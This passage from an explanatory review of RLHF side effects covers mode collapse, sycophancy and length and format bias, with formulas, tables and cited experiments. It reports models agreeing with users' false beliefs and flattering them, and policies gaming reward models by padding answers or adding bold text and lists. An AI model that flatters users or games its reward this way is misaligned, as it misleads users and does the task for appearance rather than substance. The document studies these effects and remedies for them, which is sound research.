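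Part of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before DPO began. This stage uses no preference data, so typicality bias in the labellers' choices cannot have caused that part. But imitation does not have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model can be either less or more varied than the text it should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct both errors. The demonstrations may therefore matter a great deal, because if most of them follow the same template, most outputs of a model that imitates them perfectly will follow it too.

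The measured effect of training on variety also depends on the measure used. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in whole answers, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Similar answers from different models

Using several models may not give users much more variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, reports that models from different developers give similar answers to open-ended questions. In its best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. They described the responses as forming two main clusters, one calling time a river and the other calling it a weaver.

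Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. (Some responses offered several metaphors.) In responses from 43 open models that Jiang's team had shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and a weaver in 3.3 per cent. One metaphor dominated and many others were rare, an even stronger concentration on a single idea than the original description implies.

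Time was a favourable example, though, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They also object that the original study compared pairs of answers to the same prompt with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still exceeded the original threshold for high similarity. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but nobody can say how unusual it is without people's answers to the same prompts.

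Typicality bias could explain why separate models converge. Base models learn from much of the same web text, so they probably share many of their most typical answers. If two models choose independently between two answers at 60 and 40 per cent, they agree 52 per cent of the time. If training raises the first answer to 94.5 per cent in both, they agree 90 per cent of the time, even if their developers collected separate preference data. But the figure of 80.5 per cent comes from finished models, and their base versions may already favour comparing time to a river because that is the most common comparison on the web. We would need the same measurement on the base versions to know how much training added.

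### The labellers' taste and the training objective

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective itself usually favours a single kind of answer, even with unlimited computation and perfect training.

If two good answers start out equally likely but their rewards differ by 0.1 points, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, reportedly a commonly used value. The difference in reward could reflect typicality bias, a trivial difference in quality or an error in the reward model.

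In the second case, good answers have the same reward, as when a program gives one point to every correct solution of a mathematics problem. Training then leaves their ratio unchanged at every β, as it did for the answers that tied on a rubric. If the policy solves a problem with algebra fifteen times as often as with geometry, it will still do so after training. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because the rarer solution never becomes as common as the other. Unlike in the coffee jokes, training here preserves an existing imbalance rather than enlarging it.

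Their analysis therefore implies that, unless the reference policy is already lopsided, the model will give nearly the same answer every time only if the reward favours that answer and β is small. With two equally good answers and an unbiased reward, the 60–40 split survives even at a tiny β, as the last column of the first table shows. With typicality bias but β = 1, the first answer's share rises only to 65.7 per cent.

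The two most direct criticisms of the objective give different causes for the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward causes the loss and that the penalty counteracts it. The second account is right about the cause, since removing the penalty makes the collapse complete. Slocum and colleagues' criticism is about the penalty's design, which uses a single weight to control both variety and closeness to the reference policy.

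GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards instead. Every answer $y$ above a chosen quality threshold gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $z$ is the most typical of the good answers. The extra term exactly offsets the reference policy's preference. In the 60–40 example at β = 0.1, it adds 0.04 points to the second answer's reward, and the trained policy gives both answers equally often. Because the formula replaces the original rewards of all good answers, it would also remove typicality bias among them, although the bias could still decide which answers pass the threshold. The team reports that the method improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

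Existing experiments only partly separate these causes. Kirk and colleagues compared a policy with the fine-tuned model it came from, which separates the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning but does not separate the effect of the labellers' taste from that of the objective. Slocum and colleagues changed the objective but kept the same comparisons, so the new objective must have caused the extra variety they obtained, whatever bias the data contained. The HelpSteer estimate partly isolates the labellers' taste but involves no trained policy. The success of verbalized sampling does not identify a cause either, because the method should work on a collapsed model regardless of why it collapsed.

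A more decisive test would keep the objective and β fixed and change the comparisons. One policy would learn from ordinary pairs of answers and another from pairs that are equally probable under a base model, so that labellers could not favour the more typical answer. If typicality bias is a major cause of collapse, the second policy should remain noticeably more varied.

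## Agreement with the user's mistakes

If labellers even slightly prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief, training can amplify that preference, just as it amplifies a preference for typical wording. The result is *sycophancy*, the habit of endorsing what a user says or implies even when it is false. A sycophantic answer repeats the user's own mistake, unlike the persuasive wrong answers that fooled hurried evaluators.

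*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more favourably on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it (*feedback sycophancy*). They changed their answers to factual questions to fit the user's guess (*answer sycophancy*), and a tentative wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent. They also repeated the user's misattributions of famous poems, although they could name the right poet when asked (*mimicry sycophancy*). When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions and GPT-4 on 42 per cent.

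### How strongly people favour agreement

Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in human preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the labeller's choice from these features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

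Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the strongest. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. With everything else equal, no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so agreement could shift an even split to at most about 56 to 44.

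Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, to test what happens when agreement and truth conflict. For each misconception, they compared a persuasive answer that endorsed it with a bare correction ("That seems wrong to me") and with a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

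Similarly, crowd workers who could not look anything up usually chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These percentages come from a deliberately difficult test, in which the team used a related reward model to pick each endorsement from 4,096 drafts but did not select the corrections this way. The 95 per cent figure probably also reflects a reasonable preference for a full paragraph over a one-sentence contradiction. The regression is better evidence of how labellers ordinarily choose, although it relies on GPT-4's judgement of the features.

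### Sycophancy under optimisation

If agreement raises the reward, stronger optimisation should increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues tested this by using best-of-*n* sampling with up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model, and by measuring sycophancy during two reinforcement learning runs.

| Form of sycophancy | Best-of-*n*, Claude 2's reward model | Reinforcement learning of Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning of an older 52B model |
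|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | rose | rose | rose |
| Answer | fell | no increase reported | rose |
| Mimicry | fell | rose | no clear trend |

Feedback sycophancy was the only kind that rose every time. Mimicry fell under best-of-*n* sampling but rose under reinforcement learning with the same reward model, so the outcome also depends on the starting model, the prompts and the optimisation method. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

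When Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a request for truthful answers, best-of-*n* sampling with the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers. The reward model had evidently learned something about truthfulness that was not fully reflected in its scores in ordinary conversations.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also reports an experiment in which a model was instructed to defend misconceptions and 4,096 answers were drawn for each. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal judge that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one still picked a sycophantic answer about 25 per cent of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

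### An exact formula for the change in a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why optimisation can push sycophancy in either direction. Their main theorem covers any bounded trait of an answer. Let $g(x,y)$ measure the trait. For sycophancy, $g$ is 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief in the prompt and 0 if it corrects it. Under the exact solution of the penalised objective, the average of the trait changes by

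$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

(The paper uses β for the inverse, so the formulas here are converted.)

The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so the new average of the trait $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Since $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, subtracting the old average $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, divided by $Z$. The trait therefore becomes more common exactly when answers that have it tend to have a larger $e^{r/\beta}$ under that policy.

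For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, we can replace the covariance with a comparison of two groups. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree, and $p^*$ the share after training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among correcting ones. Then

$$p^*-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

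Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

When optimisation is weak, averages of the reward itself are enough. For large β, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the change is approximately

$$p^*-p\approx\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the *reward tilt*, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers.

If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correcting one, then under Bradley-Terry labellers choose agreement 55 per cent of the time. That preference is about the size of the strongest effects in the regression by Sharma and colleagues. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, or 7.4. A policy that agreed with the user's mistake 30 per cent of the time before training would agree 76 per cent of the time afterwards, and one that started at 1 per cent would rise to 6.9 per cent.

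| β | Factor on the odds | Agreement, from 30% | Weak-optimisation estimate, from 30% | Agreement, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34.4% | 34.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 39.0% | 38.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76.0% | 72.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 95.9% | 114% | 35.5% |

The estimate works well down to β = 0.5 but gives an impossible value at β = 0.05. Shapira and colleagues point out that $p(1-p)$ is very small for a policy that is confident of the facts, which they say effectively eliminates the amplification. The last column of the table suggests that confidence protects a policy only against moderate optimisation, because at β = 0.05 even the confident policy agrees with the user's mistake more than a third of the time.

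Best-of-*n* has a similar formula. As shown earlier, it multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ in the reference policy's distribution of rewards by $n u^{n-1}$, so the trait changes by

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;u^{\,n-1}\big)$$

if ties are negligible. With two draws, this is $2p(1-p)$ times the difference in average rank between the two groups. If 30 per cent of answers agree and their average rank is 0.64, against 0.44 for corrections, choosing the better of two draws raises agreement to 38.4 per cent. Unlike the formula for the penalised objective, this one describes the procedure exactly and does not assume that training has reached its optimum.

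### Rare answers with very high scores

Reward tilt can predict the wrong direction when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards. Suppose again that 30 per cent of the reference policy's answers agree with the user's mistake. Every correction scores 1, and agreeing answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that is exceptionally charming and scores 3. The average agreeing answer scores 0.03, so the tilt is −0.97 and strongly favours correction, even though strong enough optimisation would favour the agreeing answers that score 3.

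At β = 1, agreement falls from 30 to 16 per cent, as expected from the tilt. At β = 0.1, the charming answer is weighted $e^{20}$ times as heavily as a correction, which easily makes up for its rarity, so the policy agrees almost every time.

In the same example, agreement under best-of-*n* falls to about 3 per cent with ten draws and then rises to 95 per cent with a thousand. This reversal is slower because best-of-*n* cannot make any answer more than *n* times as likely. A developer who stopped testing at 32 draws would measure 9 per cent and conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

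Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few excellent corrections have very high scores. Agreement then rises under weak optimisation and disappears under strong optimisation. They also prove that as the strength of optimisation, $1/\beta$, grows, agreement changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the *current* policy. The policy's answers change during training, so this covariance can change sign.

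If the reward model has overrated the charming answer, the same error causes both over-optimisation and the rise in sycophancy. If labellers really like the answer that much, the rise in sycophancy comes only from the bias in their preferences. The formula is the same in both cases, so a developer would have to show people the answer to find out which one applies.

### From comparisons to reward tilt

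Shapira and colleagues also trace the tilt to labellers' choices. The relevant comparisons are those between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$, which they call mixed pairs. If $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ is the probability that labellers choose agreement, the bias for a prompt is the average log-odds over such pairs:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\!\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

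When the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers correctly and data are unlimited, each log-odds equals the difference between the two fitted rewards. The reward tilt is the average of these differences, so it equals $B(x)$.

Even when labellers choose agreement in most mixed pairs, the tilt may not be positive. For example, nine out of ten agreeing answers might be plausible and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is obvious nonsense and wins only 1 per cent of the time. Labellers then choose agreement in 54 per cent of mixed pairs. In log-odds, the plausible answers score 0.41 points above a correction and the nonsense scores 4.6 points below it. The tilt is therefore negative, with agreeing answers scoring on average 0.09 points below corrections, because the nonsense loses by a much larger margin than the plausible answers win by.

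A negative tilt is little reassurance here, because it predicts the direction of change only when β is above about 10, where training barely changes the policy. At β = 0.1, the policy no longer produces nonsense and mostly gives plausible agreeing answers, so agreement rises from 30 to 96 per cent. In this example, the majority would have been a better warning than the average reward.

Real preferences rarely fit Bradley-Terry perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is still at least $B(x)-\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs and every choice probability lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If these probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, an average error of one percentage point can offset a bias of 0.11, more than half of the 0.2 in the first example. When preferences are badly inconsistent,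 the tilt and $B(x)$ can have opposite signs.

The bias favours whatever the user believes rather than one side of a debate. A dataset can therefore have equal numbers of users on each side of a question and still teach the reward model to favour agreement with each user.

### Users who rate answers to their own prompts

Labellers might favour agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's misconception. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues propose the *author-coupling conjecture*, that reward models and policies will be more sycophantic when trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts than when trained on ratings from independent labellers.

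An invented example suggests how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose that one independent labeller in five shares a user's misconception. Those who share it choose the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time, and the others choose it 45 per cent of the time, so the average is 52 per cent. If users with the misconception rate the answers to their own prompts, they choose agreement 80 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, training on the independent ratings raises the model's rate of agreement from 30 to 49 per cent, while training on the users' ratings raises it to practically 100 per cent.

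Nobody has reported a direct test of whether users favour answers that agree with their own mistakes. Sharma and colleagues asked only crowd workers who were judging other people's beliefs, so their figures may understate how much users would dislike being corrected themselves. OpenAI has blamed the flattery of its April 2025 ChatGPT update partly on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, but a single deployment cannot show whether users were rewarding agreement with their own views or praise in general. A controlled test would have users and strangers rate the same pairs of answers to the users' questions, then train one reward model on each group's ratings.

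### Measuring the tilt

To find out how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from the tests by Sharma and colleagues. In some, the user suggests an answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. They scored all 128 with public reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

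The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with suggested answers. The three reward models gave similar results despite their different sizes.

The team then drew answers from another model without either instruction and applied best-of-*n*. As *n* grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt. This is partly expected, since the reward model that had scored agreement higher also chose the answers. But the tilt was measured on one model's instructed answers and still predicted the change in another model's ordinary answers, so it was not peculiar to a single set of texts.

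A version of the second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic across all prompts. This is weaker support for the theory, because the PPO model was an existing public model that its developers had presumably optimised against a different reward model.

Sycophancy can rise overall even if most prompts favour correction, because a policy that already corrects most mistakes has more room to get worse than to improve. Suppose it agrees 10 per cent of the time on every prompt, and the tilt is +0.2 on 35 per cent of prompts and −0.2 on the rest. At β = 0.1, agreement rises to 45 per cent where the tilt is positive and falls to 1.5 per cent where it is negative, so the overall rate rises from 10 to 17 per cent. If the policy had started at 50 per cent, the same tilts would have reduced the overall rate to 39 per cent. This dependence on the starting rate may help explain why Sharma and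 colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy rise and others fall.

The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is uncertain. The team obtained the agreeing answers with an instruction not to hint that the user might be wrong, which probably made those answers more confident and encouraging. Reward models may score that style higher regardless of what the answer claims, and the team did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. Some prompts also contain no mistake to correct. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer. A positive tilt on such prompts would be harmless.

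The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models and policies fall short of both, and that over-optimisation could change the effects they predict. The best-of-*n* result supports the predicted direction of the change for the reward models they tested, but does not show how large the change would be after a full training run.

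### Agreement that training inherits

The covariance formula describes only the change from the reference policy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for when in training sycophancy first appears. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

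Researchers measured how far a claim such as "I think the answer is B" pushed the model's log-odds towards B, and compared this push with the lead that the model's own answer had before the claim. The answer can switch to B only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If the lead is 1 and the push is 2, the model switches to B. If training raises the lead to 3 and leaves the push unchanged, the model keeps its answer, although the claim influences it just as much. Since training usually makes models more confident, counting changed answers can hide this influence.

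Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Preference data cannot have caused this, and it may just reflect that professors are more often right in the text that base models learn from. Further training did make models more likely to give in during a conversation. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers, but every version with further training dropped them more often than its base model did.

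Two of those versions had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so demonstrations must account for some of the habit, perhaps because they contain polite apologies. Preference training can still make it much worse. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, PPO doubled the sycophancy rate.

Yao and colleagues note that earlier studies differed on whether sycophancy originates in pretraining, instruction tuning or preference optimisation. If deferring to a user's claim and giving in to a user's objection arise at different stages, several of those findings could be correct for the behaviour each study measured.

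### A penalty on agreement

Developers could stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,g(x,y),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\!\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and a penalty of this size cancels that factor. In the first example, the penalty is exactly 0.2 points, and agreement stays at 30 per cent. The penalty is zero when the reward already favours correction. The resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. The penalty preserves other learned preferences because it does not change the relative probabilities of two agreeing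 answers or of two correcting ones.

For the same reason, the penalty controls how often the policy agrees but not how it agrees. In the example with the charming answer, a penalty of 1.54 points at β = 0.1 returns agreement to 30 per cent, but nearly all the agreeing answers are then the charming one, the most appealing form of agreement. Under the reference policy, that answer made up only one agreeing answer in a hundred. The penalty also leaves in place any sycophancy that the reference policy already had.

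Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average. This penalty would be too large for some prompts and too small for others. Either version requires a developer to know which prompts contain a false belief, since penalising all agreement would discourage the model from confirming users' correct beliefs. Both versions also require an automatic detector of agreement, which is another proxy that the policy can exploit. For example, an answer could avoid contradicting the user but select facts that support the false belief.

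The team did not train a policy with their correction, but an earlier experiment tested a similar penalty under best-of-*n*. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's internal activations to produce a sycophancy score. They used 398 examples, including some in which the user was right, so that the probe would not treat all agreement as sycophancy. The probe was correct on 94 per cent of held-out examples.

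They subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward and used the result to choose among up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. For each poem, the user claimed to like it, claimed to dislike it or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the comments were more positive when the user claimed an opinion than when the user gave none. They measured sycophancy as the difference between how often this happened for "like" and how often it happened for "dislike".

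As the number of draws increased, the gap grew with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but shrank when the penalty was added. Starling-RM, a smaller reward model trained only on synthetic preference data, reduced the gap even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. But a policy that other developers had trained against Starling-RM by reinforcement learning was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. That comparison used only 100 poems, so the increase could be due to chance, but it is another case in which best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning with the same reward model seemed to have opposite effects.

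Papadatos and Freedman left it to later work to test how the penalty affects the general quality of answers, so the penalty may have made answers worse in other ways. They also caution that probes can be brittle. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found that a model represented three proposed kinds of sycophancy separately in its inner layers, even though their outputs looked very similar. A probe trained on examples of one kind could therefore miss another.

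Choosing the best of 32 answers shifts the policy by only 2.5 nats of KL divergence, because every candidate is an answer the original policy wrote. Reinforcement learning with the same penalty could find answers that score well on the reward model and low on the probe, whether or not they correct the user.

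## Longer answers and heavier formatting

Length is a simpler trait than sycophancy because a program can count tokens and a policy can easily write more of them. The link between length and quality is harmless in the comparison data, but a policy can exploit it by padding its answers, as in the earlier examples of Goodhart's law. *Length bias* is the tendency of a reward model or judge to rate a longer answer higher even when it is no better. *Format bias* is the same tendency to favour answers with lists, bold text and similar features.

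### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO at β = 0.04 on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by the votes of a website's users. RLCD contains synthetic preferences between chat replies, produced by prompting a model for a better and a worse reply.

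To separate the effect of length from other effects, the team grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after PPO. Any gain within a group cannot come from a shift to longer answers.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, for answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
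| Average length in tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward almost entirely by making answers longer. Only about 2 per cent of the gain remained when answers of similar length were compared, and this figure is rough because few answers before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with β = 0.12, which lengthened answers only to 120 tokens, the share was 15.1 per cent. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before PPO began, so the policy had less to gain by writing more.

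If longer answers win 55.7 per cent of comparisons, the reward difference is only 0.23 points, but at β = 0.04 the exact solution multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300. The reward model also seems to have learned a stronger preference for length than this, since its scores have a correlation of 0.72 with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. Its confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. The longer answer had usually won in the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, and the shorter one in those it ranked confidently but wrongly. Length was apparently one of the few patterns it could easily learn from noisy data. Its accuracy on WebGPT was 61.5 per cent, only six points better than always choosing the longer answer.

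Other preferences can favour short answers. For example, a brief refusal is often harmless. When the team trained a reward model on comparisons for harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers.

### Length as the only reward

The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

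The reward is highest at a target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with the model's answers before PPO. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
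| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as the reward model. Each figure comes from 500 comparisons, so the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

The judges may not have been responding to length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers sampled without this training gave longer answers than the policy trained on the formula, but these won only about half their comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. That fits the poor results without the penalty, although they did not test the explanation separately. They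 also acknowledge that the judges may have a length bias of their own.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

To test format bias, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers containing a given feature, removed only that feature, and had judges and reward models compare the two versions, with 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text in 89.5 per cent of pairs, with emojis in 87 per cent and with a list in 76 per cent (counting ties as half). One open reward model scored the bold version higher in 95.5 per cent of pairs, but the emoji version higher in only 15 per cent.

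The team also compared preferred and rejected answers in existing datasets. Users of Chatbot Arena preferred longer answers, bold text and lists, though generally less strongly than GPT-4 did. The answers they preferred averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for those they rejected. In another dataset, where GPT-4 made the choices, the averages were 325 words for preferred answers and 239 for rejected ones. GPT-4 also favoured answers with emojis and links, but people did not.

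To find out how little data can create a format bias, the researchers removed every comparison containing the formatting feature from a training set. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always won, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture.

| Added comparisons, as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
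|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The full training set had 71,600 comparisons before any such removal, so 0.7 per cent is about 500 pairs at most. These pairs are unusually effective because the two answers in each differ only in format, which leaves the reward model no other difference to learn from. The team had also removed all other examples of the feature, so nothing in the rest of the data contradicted these pairs. In an ordinary dataset, where answers with lists are sometimes rejected, the same 500 pairs would probably matter less.

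Optimisation then increased the formatting. With a reward model biased towards both features, best-of-*n* raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. Training had a larger effect on a different model that had started with almost no bold text:

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
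|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

All the models were trained on the same number of prompts. With three rounds of DPO, the reward model scores fresh answers from the current policy in each round. If answers with lists score highest in one round, more of the next round's candidates contain lists, and the bias compounds. The same can happen during PPO.

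Heavy formatting also appeared without the artificial bias. Other developers had trained two public models from the same starting point without the injected pairs. One used bold text in 41.5 per cent of answers and lists in 48.7 per cent, while the other used bold text in 7.9 per cent and lists in 57.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content, so even a modest format bias makes the reward easy to raise.

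### Penalties, balanced data and separate scores

The most obvious remedy is to lower the reward with each extra token. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but the shorter answers won only 44 per cent of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. A KL penalty can limit length indirectly. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, it reduced a Llama 3.1 policy's average answer from 341 to 261 tokens, still far above the 142 before training.

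Developers can also correct the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and won 57 per cent of comparisons with those of the ordinary PPO policy. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than guessing (52.6 per cent). On RLCD, its scores still correlated with length (0.62), so balancing the wins does not guarantee that the bias is gone.

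A third approach separates quality from length or format inside the reward model. The network produces two scores, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_F$ for the unwanted feature, and developers fit their sum to the labellers' choices. They add a term to the training loss:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q,\,c)\big|-\rho(r_F,\,c)$$

Here $c$ counts the feature, such as list items, and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of answers. Minimising this term pushes the correlation between the quality score and the count towards zero, so that the other score carries it instead. The policy then trains on $r_Q$ alone. ODIN (2024) does this for length. In the comparison by Beigi and colleagues, it reduced the average answer to 192 tokens. Its win rate over the initial model, as judged by GPT-4o, was 62.4 per cent, against 56.2 per cent for ordinary PPO.

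Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting. Their ordinary reward model scored the bold version higher in 89 per cent of test pairs and the list version in 92.5 per cent. With separate scores, these figures fell to 50.5 and 53 per cent, while accuracy on a standard reward-model test stayed about the same or improved. Deleting all comparisons that included formatted answers removed the bias equally well, but it discarded 57 per cent of the data, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent.

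### Length-controlled evaluation

Length bias also affects the tests that developers use to judge progress. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and developers could raise their win rate just by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method, it fits a logistic regression that predicts GPT-4's choice from the model, the prompt and the difference in length. In simplified form,

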